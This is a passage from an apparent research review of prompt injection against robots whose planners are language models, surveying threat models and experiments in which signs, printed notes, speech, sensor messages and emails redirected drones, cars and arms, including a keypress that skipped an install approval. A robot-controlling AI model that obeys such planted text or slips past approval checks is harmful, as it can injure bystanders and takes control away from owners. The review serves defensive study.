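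General models have also caught up in spatial understanding, which used to be the main argument for a specially trained orchestrator. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw floor plans from photographs of apartments. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 came near the bottom, below many newer general models. A robot fetching something from another room needs a similar sense of how the rooms connect, though drawing a floor plan isn't the same as planning a robot's work.

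The lower model may no longer have to be a specialist either. Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, reported in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that language models now hold the top two places in its index, ahead of every architecture built for robots. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% between August and November 2026. The rise from 17% to 25% had taken the whole previous year. Playground also notes that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved, that robots remain slow, and that the most capable systems cost the most to run. A factory that needs a bracket every few seconds therefore still has good reason to want a small, fast VLA.

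A planner's skill with text doesn't reliably predict how well it will direct a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. In the simulations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The team designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate in an ordinary home should be much lower. But an orchestrator works from camera images, and a model that would refuse in writing to hand a toddler a knife can still order a robot to do it if it misunderstands what they show.

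## Why text that reaches the planner can act as a command

A planner that misunderstands a camera image can give a harmful order by accident. Somebody can also cause such an order on purpose, by writing text that the planner will read. How easily they could do this depends on the design:

| Design | Text that reaches the planner | Who can write it | What comes out | What limits the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
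| SayCan | Example plans, the user's request, the skills chosen so far | Developers and the user | One skill from a fixed list | The list and the success scores |
| Inner Monologue (kitchen version) | The same, plus object lists, failure reports and answers to questions | Developers, the user, whoever describes the scene, and software that adds fixed phrases | One skill from a fixed list, or a question | The list and the success scores |
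| Code as Policies | Function names, example programs, object names, earlier programs, the request | Developers, the user, the object detector, other programs | A Python program | The supplied functions and a ban on some Python features |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | The request, any writing visible to the cameras, web pages, documents such as an itinerary | Developers, the user, authors of those pages and documents, anyone who can put a sign in view | A sentence for the VLA, or a call to another tool | The models' training, the VLA's abilities, and safety software such as collision avoidance |

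SayCan is the most restricted in both the text it takes in and the output it allows. Text does steer its arm, because the network that moves the arm takes the chosen skill's description as an input, as Ahn and colleagues explain, but that description always comes from SayCan's list of skills. Code as Policies allows a much wider range of outputs than Inner Monologue but takes in less text from the surroundings. Gemini Robotics is the least restricted in both input and output. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, Google's protections include reasoning about safety before acting and low-level collision avoidance, but no list of permitted sentences.

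### What a measurement can do in a conventional controller

A conventional controller computes

u = K(r, x)

where r is the target, x is the measurement and u is the signal to the motor. The PID controller is one example of K. The target comes from the operator, usually by way of the task program and the motion planner.

If the target for a joint is 30 degrees and the sensor reads 5 degrees too low, the controller turns the joint until the reading is 30, which leaves the joint at 35. Someone who could falsify the reading continuously could drive the joint anywhere within its limits and do serious damage. But the measurement is a number in a fixed place in the controller's formula, so no value of it can change the 30-degree target or start a different task.

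Task programs sometimes let a measurement choose a target. A parcel-sorting robot reads a label and sends the parcel to the matching chute, so anyone who swaps the label redirects the parcel. But a programmer wrote that rule and limited the label to selecting one of the chutes. Writing "take this to the car park" under the barcode has no effect, because no rule in the program uses those words.

### Instructions and observations in one prompt

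A language-model planner computes

a = f(s, i, o)

where s is the developer's standing instructions, i is the user's request, o is the observations and a is the planner's answer. Written this way, the inputs look as separate as r and x. In practice, the software joins them into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what should follow the whole sequence:

a = f(s + i + o)

Here + means joining end to end. In a vision-language model, the vectors for camera images go into the same sequence. Any part of the sequence can influence the choice of goal, not only s and i.

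Developers put labels or special markers between the parts of the prompt and train the model to give the parts different weight. The labels are tokens too, so they work only as well as the model has learned to use them. The order of the parts isn't a reliable guide either. *Inner Monologue* reports that its planner usually handled a new human instruction at a point where none of the worked examples had one, so an instruction could take effect outside its usual place.

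*ASIDE* (2025) traces part of the problem to how models represent words. An ordinary model starts with the same vector for a word whether it appears in an instruction or in a document to be summarised. In earlier experiments reviewed in the paper, none of the tested models reliably separated instructions from data, and neither rewording the prompt nor further training solved the problem. The paper proposes rotating the vectors of all data tokens so that, from the first step, the model receives different signals for data and instructions. This improved separation even without training aimed at safety. To use it on a robot, developers would still have to decide which tokens count as data, and the model would still have to learn what the rotation means.

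Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this problem to one in the old telephone network, which carried control tones on the same line as voices, so a caller could control the switch by whistling. AT&T ended this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s.

In SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, text typed into a form runs as a database command. The usual remedy is a parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the database a fixed command with a blank in it and sends the user's text separately to fill the blank. The database can't interpret that text as an instruction, whatever it contains, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains. Prompts have no such blank, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not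 SQL injection* that current language models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt".

A separate channel for commands would be harder to add to a robot planner than to a telephone switch, because observations are supposed to change the plan. A robot that ignored all writing would drive across a floor marked "wet" and wait at a lift marked "out of order". Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, call what is missing "semantic authority". A robot has to work out both what a piece of text means and what it is allowed to change. A sensible rule might be that a sign can affect how the robot does its task but can't give it a new one. This rule has exceptions, such as a sign telling everyone to leave the building.

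### A note on a box

Suppose a user asks a robot to bring a box from the counter, and a colleague has left a note on the box that reads "Please take this to the storeroom." Nobody means any harm, and the colleague may have written the note for a person.

The words on the note have no effect on a conventional arm. If the paper covers an edge of the box, though, the recognition software might misjudge the box's position and the gripper might miss.

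The same is true of SayCan, whose camera images never enter the language model's prompt. The note could change the value function's estimate for "pick up the box", as any piece of paper could. Its words would reach the language model only if the user typed or read them to the robot, and then they would be part of the user's own request.

With Inner Monologue, the result depends on who or what describes the scene. An object detector would report a box but not the words on the note. In the kitchen experiments, though, a person could answer the planner's questions in free text. If the person answers a question about what is on the counter by mentioning the box and repeating the colleague's request that it go to the storeroom, that request is now in the prompt. The planner might then choose "go to the storeroom", if that skill is on its list.

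The published version of Code as Policies would receive a list of object names, such as "box" and "bowl", so it would also miss the note's words. A developer might reasonably add text-reading software so that users could ask for "the box marked fragile". The note's words could then enter the prompt as part of an object's name, next to the user's instruction. Liang and colleagues also allow another program to write the instruction, and if that program had used the note, the model could not detect this. Once the generated program is running, the note matters only if that program calls the language model again.

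The Gemini Robotics orchestrator can read the note directly from the camera image. It might ignore the note, ask the user about it, or tell the VLA to take the box to the storeroom. In the last case, the VLA receives an ordinary instruction with no sign that it came from the note. The VLA also receives camera images, so the note could in principle affect it even if the orchestrator's instruction was correct.

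A filter for malicious text would not flag the colleague's note. Whether the robot should follow the note depends on what the user wanted. If the user had asked the robot to clear the counter, taking the box to the storeroom would have been helpful.

### The ways in

Security researchers describe such possibilities in threat models, which set out who might attack a system, what they could reach and what they would need to know. In their survey of robots controlled by language models, Huang and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters. A gray-box attacker knows some of it, such as which model plans the tasks. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge and can only give the robot input from outside. Attacking through text in the surroundings requires very little knowledge. In the threat model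 of *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of teams of robots, the attacker can observe only the environment and the names of the agents.

The main ways for text to reach a planner are:

| Way in | Example | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's words | A typed or spoken request | The operator's account, or a robot that accepts requests from anyone |
| Writing in the surroundings | A sign, label or screen | Access to a place the robot will see |
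| Speech in the surroundings | A bystander or a television | To be within range of the microphone |
| Web pages and documents | A page of local recycling rules | Control over a page that the planner opens |
| Memory | Notes saved from an earlier task | One earlier chance to affect what the robot saves |
| Sensor and status messages | A reading that software turns into a sentence | Access to the robot's network, or influence over what the sensor measures |
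| Other robots | A report that a shelf is empty | Influence over one robot in the team |

The operator's words are a special case because the operator is supposed to give orders, and the danger there is a jailbreak. In 2024, University of Pennsylvania researchers achieved a 100% jailbreak rate on a four-legged robot, a wheeled vehicle and a self-driving simulator (Wojcik, 2024, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*). Liu and colleagues point out that many jailbreaks that work on text still do no physical harm because the robot lacks the skill, can't reach the object or stops to avoid a collision.

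Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, show how the other sources are combined in one prompt. They model a robot whose planner is a language model in the cloud and examine six points where data enters or leaves the protected parts of the system. One component, the prompt builder, combines the user's instruction, a description of the scene, saved notes from earlier steps and the developer's safety rules. It includes whatever it receives. In the system they model, nothing between the user and the robot independently checks whether the resulting plan is safe.

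Words on a sign can enter the planner's prompt through the robot's camera when software describes the image in text and includes them in the description. Speech could enter in a similar way if the robot transcribes everything it hears without identifying the speaker.

Planners increasingly receive text from web pages because recent ones can look things up on their own. SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind launches Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to meet precise physical AI demands* (2026) reports that the model, which Google released in April 2026, can call Google Search as a built-in tool. Nagaraja and colleagues distinguish between pages fetched by the robot's own software, which can at least record or check the text, and pages fetched by the cloud model while it prepares its answer. In the second case, the robot's software may receive only the finished plan, and engineers investigating an accident would then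 have no local record that a web page was involved.

If the robot saves misleading text to memory as a note about its work, the prompt builder may retrieve that note for every similar task, long after the original sign or page is gone. Summaries could make this worse by keeping a false claim but dropping its source.

Even a sensor reading can become text. *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots running ROS 2, uses "prompt injection" for any hostile change to input that ends up in the prompt, including sensor data. A false distance reading used to affect only the software that steers around obstacles. In a robot with a language-model planner, software may also write the reading into the prompt as a statement about the world, and the model may base a whole plan on it. Some messages contain free text as well as numbers, and that text could carry an instruction.

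*When Prompts Control Robots* notes that in a team of robots, every agent that uses tools to read outside material is exposed to injection. The least protected robot may therefore give an attacker a route to the others.

Research covers these routes unevenly. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks up to August 2026 and grouped them by the parts of the system involved, with some records in more than one group. Altered images and other sensor signals appear in 29 records, the user's instructions in 15, signs and similar content in the surroundings in 10, and messages between robots in four. Memory, retrieved documents and other background text appear in only two. As Liu and colleagues say, these counts measure researchers' attention, so the low count for memory is not evidence that memory is safe.

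### Attackers already break into ordinary robots

Robots were insecure long before anyone connected a language model to them. The original version of ROS doesn't check who sent a message, so any program that can reach the robot's network can publish a new target. This lets an attacker set r in the controller's formula directly. ROS 2 has optional security features, but researchers have found weaknesses in how people configure them and store the keys.

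A flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree shows how serious a conventional attack can be. The flaw, which security researchers disclosed on 20 September 2025, was in the Bluetooth interface that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi. It gave an attacker complete control of the robot's computer. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists two four-legged models and two humanoids as affected. An infected robot could also infect other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range. *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the official severity score as 7.3 out of 10.

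Finding such flaws is also getting easier. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that an AI tool found 38 vulnerabilities in three consumer robots without expert guidance. An attacker who fully controls a robot's computer doesn't need to manipulate its planner through text, so conventional flaws may well be the bigger danger for many robots now in use.

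The Unitree flaw also let data act as a command. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) attributes it partly to software that didn't properly check the Wi-Fi details it received. Wi-Fi details have a known format, so a programmer can fix the flaw with an update that rejects or safely handles everything else, and the robot can still do all its old tasks. But a planner that reads signs has no comparable format to check against, because it is meant to understand ordinary language.

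Better network security would not solve the problem with signs either. If the camera adds a digital signature to its messages, the planner can verify that an image came from the camera, but not that the words in the image came from someone entitled to give orders. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers, concludes that robots built on these models inherit the older threats and face new ones. An intruder on the robot's network could also combine the two by sending a message that ends up in the prompt.

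### Altered images already fooled neural networks

Robots also used neural networks for vision before they had language-model planners, and researchers had shown that small changes to an image, or a printed patch, could make such a network mistake one object for another. These attacks still matter, and they may be worse against a VLA than against a network that only labels pictures, because each wrong movement changes the next camera image and the errors can build up.

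An attacker can specify more of a robot's behaviour through text that reaches its planner than by fooling its object detector. A fooled detector reports the wrong object or position, and the robot continues with the task it already had, whereas text can name a different task, a destination and an order of steps. Nagaraja and colleagues argue that an altered image can only cause misclassification in a conventional system, but can affect the whole plan in a robot with a language-model planner. This understates the danger of misclassification, since a car that fails to recognise a stop sign can kill someone.

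Liu and colleagues treat altered pixels and written instructions as separate kinds of attack. Altered pixels make the robot perceive the scene wrongly, whereas written instructions can mislead a robot that reads every word correctly, because it treats the words as an order. More accurate vision helps against altered pixels but may make written instructions more dangerous, because a robot that can read small or untidy handwriting can read more stray instructions. Writing a note also takes no technical skill, while an effective patch usually requires some computation and has to work from different angles and in different light.

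### Models are getting better at ignoring stray instructions

The most serious challenge to the argument is that training may solve the problem. A model doesn't need a separate channel for instructions if it reliably recognises which text has authority, much as a person can read a note without feeling obliged to obey it. There is some evidence of progress. Google says in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that the model follows safety policies better than earlier ones on tasks designed to make it fail. *RIPA* found large differences between models that had little to do with their size, which suggests that training matters a good deal.

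Training therefore changes how often a planner obeys the wrong text, but it can't yet guarantee that this never happens. A parameterised query does give a database that guarantee, because it keeps input from being run as a command. If a planner follows 1% of hostile texts and the results are independent, somebody who tries 100 different texts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). The results probably aren't independent, because a model that ignores one text is likely to ignore similar ones. But a text that works on one robot may work on every robot with the same model.

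Developers also can't just train a planner to ignore more text, because it would start to miss the warnings and labels it needs. How much it should ignore depends on the place and the task, and a household robot will meet combinations that nobody included in its training. Liu and colleagues therefore treat training as a foundation for other protections. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC believes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and that defenders should focus on reducing its impact. For a robot, that means limiting what a misled planner can make it do.

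## Experiments in which text in the surroundings redirected robots

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether a sign could change the decisions of drones and vehicles that rely on a vision-language model. The researchers, from the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, put readable signs in the camera's view but did not change the robot's software or the user's request. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) calls *CHAI* the first academic study of such attacks on robots.

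### Signs in front of drones and vehicles

The signs targeted three systems. The first picks a roof for a drone's emergency landing. The second, DriveLM, answers a series of questions about a road scene and then chooses a driving action. The third, CloudTrack, helps a drone find a vehicle from a description, such as a missing patrol car. The team ran each one with GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5 8B, a small open-weight model. An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

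The headline success rates are 95.5% for CloudTrack, 81.8% for DriveLM and 72.8% for the landing task. The paper's detailed results for CloudTrack are slightly lower, at 92% with GPT-4o and 92.5% with InternVL. The table below covers only images that the team did not use to prepare the signs. This is a fairer test because an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
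|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| DriveLM | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

GPT-4o almost never gave the attacker's answer when there was no sign, so the signs account for nearly all of its failures. InternVL gave that answer in a third of the driving images without a sign, and the signs added only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to redirect because it reads text better. If so, better vision makes written instructions more dangerous.

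The attacker in these tests couldn't touch the robot or inspect the model's internals, but could test signs on the same model beforehand. The attacker also knew the robot's task and the developer's standing instructions, which is much more than a passer-by would know.

Plain signs often failed. In one example, a person held up a sign telling a DriveLM car to go while pedestrians were crossing, and the model correctly chose to stop. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs worked 72.75% of the time when both their wording and appearance were carefully designed. Signs with well-chosen words but an ordinary appearance worked 25.5% of the time, and carefully designed signs with poorly chosen words worked 6.3% of the time.

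CloudTrack was an exception, because ordinary-looking signs misled GPT-4o in 87% of images. The sign identified the wrong car as the one the police were looking for. Since it contained no order and might have misled a person too, this result is weaker evidence than the driving results that models mistake text for instructions.

For the physical test, the team placed a second small vehicle in front of a robotic car, so the right command was to stop. They fixed a printed sign to the obstacle or beside it and varied the lighting and positions. GPT-4o's command was to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. The rates for InternVL were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to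 move.

Burbano and colleagues define success in this test as the car moving forward and colliding, but they evaluated the signs on photographs taken in these conditions, so the rates appear to count commands rather than crashes. They did let a simulated drone complete its landing. Without a sign, it always chose the clear roof over the one covered in debris. When the debris-covered roof had a sign, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even though the camera's view kept changing as it descended.

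### Printed notes on a sorting table

A note lying on a robot's table is a simpler case, and closer to what could happen by accident. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a real robot's workspace from above, with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. The user asked the robot to put a fruit in the blue basket. The team tested 20 printed notes and one harmless one with three phrasings of the request, three layouts and three models, running each combination ten times for a total of 5,670 trials.

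The team also checked whether each model's written explanation mentioned the note. It did in 99.9% of the successful attacks, so the overall success rate is roughly the share of explanations that mentioned the note multiplied by the share of those cases where the model followed it.

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it, if mentioned | Overall success of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
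| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini reached similar totals in different ways. GPT-4o usually didn't mention the note in its explanation, and when it did, it mostly obeyed the note. Gemini mentioned notes more often and rejected more of them. Qwen did better at both mentioning notes and rejecting them.

Notes that looked like generic labels never changed the plan. Notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system redirected GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on how the user phrased the request. When the user spelled out the whole sorting rule, Gemini's overall redirection rate rose from 21% to 41%, apparently because there was then a stated rule for the notes to replace.

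The 5,670 trials make these results look more precise than they are. The ten repeats of each combination used the same photograph and the least random setting, so the evidence is closer to 567 separate tests. Samarakoon and colleagues also scored only the written plan, so the arm never moved.

*Extended to Reality* (2026) tested whether text on physical objects could mislead a model in an office, a home and a suburban neighbourhood. The attacks were least successful outdoors, but even there they changed how the model interpreted the scene in 43% to 50% of cases. This test also did not include robot movement.

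### Three ways into one simulated robot

*RIPA*, from June 2026, compares visible text, sound and false sensor readings as ways to attack a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot running ROS 2. In the test of visible text, the language model received the words on an object's label and chose between two zones, and software turned its answer into wheel speeds. The attack succeeded if the robot drove towards the wrong zone.

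One hostile text openly told the robot to drop its task. The other two imitated the formatting of a prompt. Each model received each text 100 times:

| Model | Open order | Imitated formatting, first text | Imitated formatting, second text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n (about 4 billion parameters) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
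| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (about 284 billion) | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Two models fully resisted the open order but didn't resist the other texts at all. Their training may have covered typical override phrases but not other forms of the same attack, though the paper doesn't test this. A developer who tried only the open order would have concluded that these models were safe.

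*RIPA* also warns against small samples. With five runs each, every result looked like 0% or 100%, including one that turned out to be 61% over 100 runs. The 61% is probably too low, because in 15 of those runs the model's answer arrived too late and was counted as a failed attack. Of the 85 runs with a timely answer, about 72% went to the wrong zone. A hundred runs of one text give a precise result only for that text, and *RIPA* tested just three texts.

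These results are further limited because the robot also took its ordinary orders from the object's label. Anyone who could replace the label could have sent the robot to the other zone without an injection. The experiment tested which of two instructions on a label the model would follow, but not the more worrying case of a sign overriding a request from the robot's owner.

To test sound, the author generated spoken versions of the three texts, ran each through speech recognition once, and gave each transcript to DeepSeek-V4-Flash 30 times. The attacks succeeded in 89 of 90 runs, and the one failure was a timeout. Speech recognition had badly garbled one text, with a word error rate of 92%, but the model still recovered its intended meaning, so background noise or poor transcription is not a dependable protection.

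The false sensor readings, which also reached the planner as text, made the robot turn or stop as the attacker intended in all 90 runs. Two of the three results are not specific to language models, since any robot should turn if its sensor reports an obstacle ahead and stop if it reports obstacles on every side. The third is more telling because the planner stopped even though the readings showed a clear path ahead and obstacles in the other seven directions.

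The paper acknowledges that an attacker who can send such readings over the robot's network could usually send motor commands too, but it argues that false readings are harder to detect afterwards. The log would show a robot responding sensibly to an obstacle, with no suspicious command.

### How text meant for one robot reaches another

*When Prompts Control Robots*, from August 2026, studies several robots that share a planner. The experiments took place in a simulated kitchen and used LLaMAR, a planning system that makes a series of language model calls. One call divides the job into subtasks, another chooses an action for every robot, and a third judges which subtasks are complete. All the calls used GPT-4o-mini. The study had 252 runs, but most conditions had only five, so small differences between conditions mean little.

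The team compared direct injection, which adds text to the task, with indirect injection, which adds it to the list of things the robot perceives. For indirect injection, the researchers inserted the text themselves rather than having a camera read it from a sign, so they call their rates an upper bound.

The first experiments used one robot, whose normal job was to put food in the fridge. In 54 of 80 runs with injected text, the robot did at least part of what the text asked. In ten of those, it also finished its normal job, so a check on whether the job was done would have found nothing wrong. It ignored the text and completed its job in only six runs. In the other 20, it did neither, although it also failed in three of ten runs without an attack.

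Direct and indirect injection were about equally effective for a simple goal, breaking two objects. On average, the robot completed 57% of the goal with direct injection and 63% with indirect. For a four-step goal, putting a knife in a microwave and closing the door, direct injection was clearly more effective, at 45% against 15%. An instruction with no pretext was also less effective when given as an observation than as part of the task, so GPT-4o-mini's response depended somewhat on where the instruction appeared.

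The paper attributes the four-step result to the fact that the call that writes subtasks sees the task but not the observations. But it also reports a later experiment in which injected observations changed the subtasks. The difference between the channels may well be real, but its cause is less clear than the paper suggests.

Hostile text in one robot's observations sometimes redirected other robots too. In the standard set-up, a single prompt contains every robot's observations, and the model replies with one action for each robot. With two robots, Alice and Bob, Bob acted on hostile text in Alice's observations in all five runs, but text in Bob's observations never affected Alice. With three robots, each of the other two acted on text given to the first in three of five runs, while text given to the last affected neither of the others.

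The paper attributes this to the model choosing Alice's action before it reaches the text in Bob's observations. That can't be right if both sets of observations are in the prompt, because the model receives the whole prompt before it starts to answer. A simpler explanation is that the model tended to give the extra work to robots later in the list. When both robots received the text, Bob took an average of 7.2 hostile actions and Alice took 2.4. Alice was also doing more of the normal job, which may be another reason the model chose Bob.

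To test whether the shared prompt was responsible, the team used a separate language model call to choose each robot's actions, containing only that robot's observations. Bob then took no hostile actions in five runs. With the shared prompt, Bob had taken hostile actions in eight of ten runs across two experiments, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Alice still followed the text in her own observations.

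The robots still shared a memory and a list of subtasks. A more elaborate text got into the shared memory in all five runs and into Bob's stated reasons for his actions in four. In one run, Bob acted on it after finishing his normal work. The risk of spread therefore depends on everything the robots' prompts share, including saved notes. A team of robots with entirely separate models could avoid this route, but the text might still spread through messages between them.

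Injected text could also cause lasting damage. In one task, the robot had to put a mug in the fridge, and the injected text was an instruction to break the mug. The robot broke it in 19 of 20 runs, always before moving it. Even if the robot then returned to the task, it could complete at most two-thirds of it.

### False warnings that stop a robot

An attacker may only want a robot to stop working. This is easier than making it act harmfully, because a robot should stop when somebody warns it of danger. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested whether false but plausible spoken warnings would stop a robot.

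Four models each received a generated picture of a household scene, a task such as fetching a bottle, and a transcript of what the robot's microphone had supposedly picked up. Each model chose its next action from a list of 25, including stopping. Without protective instructions, the models stopped in about 10% to 40% of cases with a warning, averaged over all 15 warnings. They stopped in fewer than 0.5% of cases without a warning.

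Rates for the most effective warnings were much higher, reaching as high as 98.3% when Gemini 3 Flash received three different warnings at once. Repeating the same warning usually added little and sometimes made the model less likely to stop. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treated different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. This would be sensible if the warnings came from separate sensors, but a model reading a transcript can't tell that they all came from a single loudspeaker.

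The models could sometimes check a warning against the picture. Warnings about hazards that a camera would show rarely worked, while a claimed fault inside the robot was harder to dismiss. Safety training wasn't the main reason the models stopped, at least for Qwen3-VL. A version with most of that training removed stopped about as often, 14.5% of the time compared with 13.8% for the original.

To find out whether warnings could keep a robot from working, Steinberg and Gal also ran four-turn conversations in which the model could see its earlier replies. The models stopped in 24% (GPT-5-Nano) to 87% (Qwen3-VL) of the turns that contained a warning. The warnings disrupted 46% to 99.5% of those turns if needless alerts to people and replies that did nothing for the task are also counted.

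They conclude that conversation makes the attack three to four times as effective for two of the models, but the comparison is doubtful because their lower figures for single decisions include the weak warnings. With only the five strongest warnings, Qwen3-VL stopped 84% of the time in single decisions, and GPT-5-Nano stopped 70% of the time, far more than its 24% in conversation. The safer conclusion is that models don't learn to ignore false warnings within four turns, though an attacker would still have to keep issuing them.

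A false report in the surroundings can have the same effect without mentioning danger to anyone. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, text that made the fridge seem unusable stopped the robot from storing any food in each of ten runs, and the robot rarely found anything else to do.

These stoppages are less alarming than a robot carrying a knife to the wrong place, but they could matter in a warehouse or hospital. They are also harder to prevent. Steinberg and Gal found that telling a model to distrust what it hears also makes it ignore most real hazards.

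### Tests on models from 2026

In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested three OpenAI models from autumn 2026: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Each model ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. The tests also covered harmful requests from users and ordinary requests that were dangerous in the given scene.

The hostile text reached the agent through emails, supposed updates from the robot's manufacturer and messages from the robot's own software. Injection succeeded in nine or ten of 11 cases (82% to 91%), a difference too small to support a ranking of the models. Astra's result barely changed with the amount of reasoning it did.

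No model refused or asked for confirmation in any recorded run, even when the injection failed, so the failed injections don't show that the models recognised the attacks.

Some attacks succeeded without any movement. In one, an email led the agent to reduce how far a joint could turn. Sun and Zhang counted the attack as successful once the agent had changed the setting, which is reasonable because the change would affect every later task. In a different attack, the text asked the arm to press a key that approved the installation of malicious software. A coding agent would normally need the user's approval to install it through software, but pressing a physical key avoids that check.

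The team also ran five tasks on a real arm, once each, and Astra produced the harmful result every time. These tasks tested harmful requests and dangerous scenes, such as wiping an exposed computer part with a wet tissue, and none involved injection.

Other recent tests on real robot arms also left out signs. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six models by giving them unsafe instructions directly. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly refused to mutilate a human-shaped object. These refusals show that recent models can reject some harmful orders while controlling a robot, but they don't show how the models would respond to a sign. Each extra model took only three to eight hours to test once the equipment was ready, so a similar experiment with signs seems practical.

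### How close the tests come to real use

The studies with the most detailed results differ in how much of a real attack they reproduced:

| Study | Did a real camera read the text? | Did a robot move? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | Yes, in the vehicle test | In the simulated landing; the vehicle test used photographs | GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Yes | No | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL |
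| *RIPA* | No | In simulation | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and four smaller or older models |
| *When Prompts Control Robots* | No | In simulation | GPT-4o-mini |
| Steinberg and Gal | No, the text stood for speech | No | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5, Qwen3-VL |
| Sun and Zhang | No, the text came from emails and software | In simulation, for some attacks | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra |

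None of the success rates comes from a test that combined a real sign, a physical robot that moved in response, and a current model. The studies with real signs used models from 2024 and 2025, and the study with the newest models delivered its text through software.

Simulation probably overstates how often an attack would end in physical harm. In the simulated kitchen, almost every hostile action the model attempted succeeded, whereas a real gripper might have missed the mug. Simulators also get physical details wrong. This one let a robot slice an egg it had already broken, so the measured damage to its task was too small. Most of the tests also left out safeguards that a commercial robot might have, such as a filter on incoming text or a person watching.

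It is harder to say which way the models' age biases the results. Newer models may have had more training against injection, but they are also more capable of carrying out a hostile plan. The results with GPT-6 models are a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away. But they cover only 11 cases, and the injected text reached the models by a different route, so they can't show how often those models would follow instructions in a note on a table.

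A model's resistance to one kind of text is poor evidence of its resistance to another. Qwen3-VL-32B followed only 5% of the printed notes in the sorting experiment, far fewer than the other two models. But when it heard the five strongest spoken warnings, it stopped 84% of the time, more than any other model in that study. A single "injection resistance" score for a robot would hide such differences.

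There appears to be no publicly documented case, outside research, of someone redirecting a robot with text in its surroundings. The nearest examples are demonstrations. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* describes a controlled test in which the research group DARKNAVY took over a commercial humanoid by voice. The humanoid then passed the exploit to a second robot over a short-range wireless link. The test shows that speech can be a way into a commercial product, but the spread to the second robot resembles a conventional software attack, and it isn't clear how far the voice takeover depended on a language model following instructions.

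Conventional security flaws have already put a person at risk. According to OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), security researcher Andreas Makris took remote control of robot lawnmowers from Germany and nearly ran over a journalist in the United States. The attack didn't require a sign or a spoken instruction.

The lack of known incidents is only mildly reassuring, because robots that read signs and choose their own tasks are still uncommon in places where strangers could try this. If a robot did follow a stray note, its owner might well blame ordinary unreliability.

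## Checks on the planner and on what it orders

Since training can't guarantee that a planner will ignore every stray instruction, developers also need checks on the planner's orders and the robot's resulting movements. The lowest-level checks are much older than language models and were meant to protect factory workers from ordinary robots.

### Limits on speed, force and distance

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the companies that set up a robot for a particular job. The revision added the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. It also introduced requirements on cybersecurity where it affects safety.

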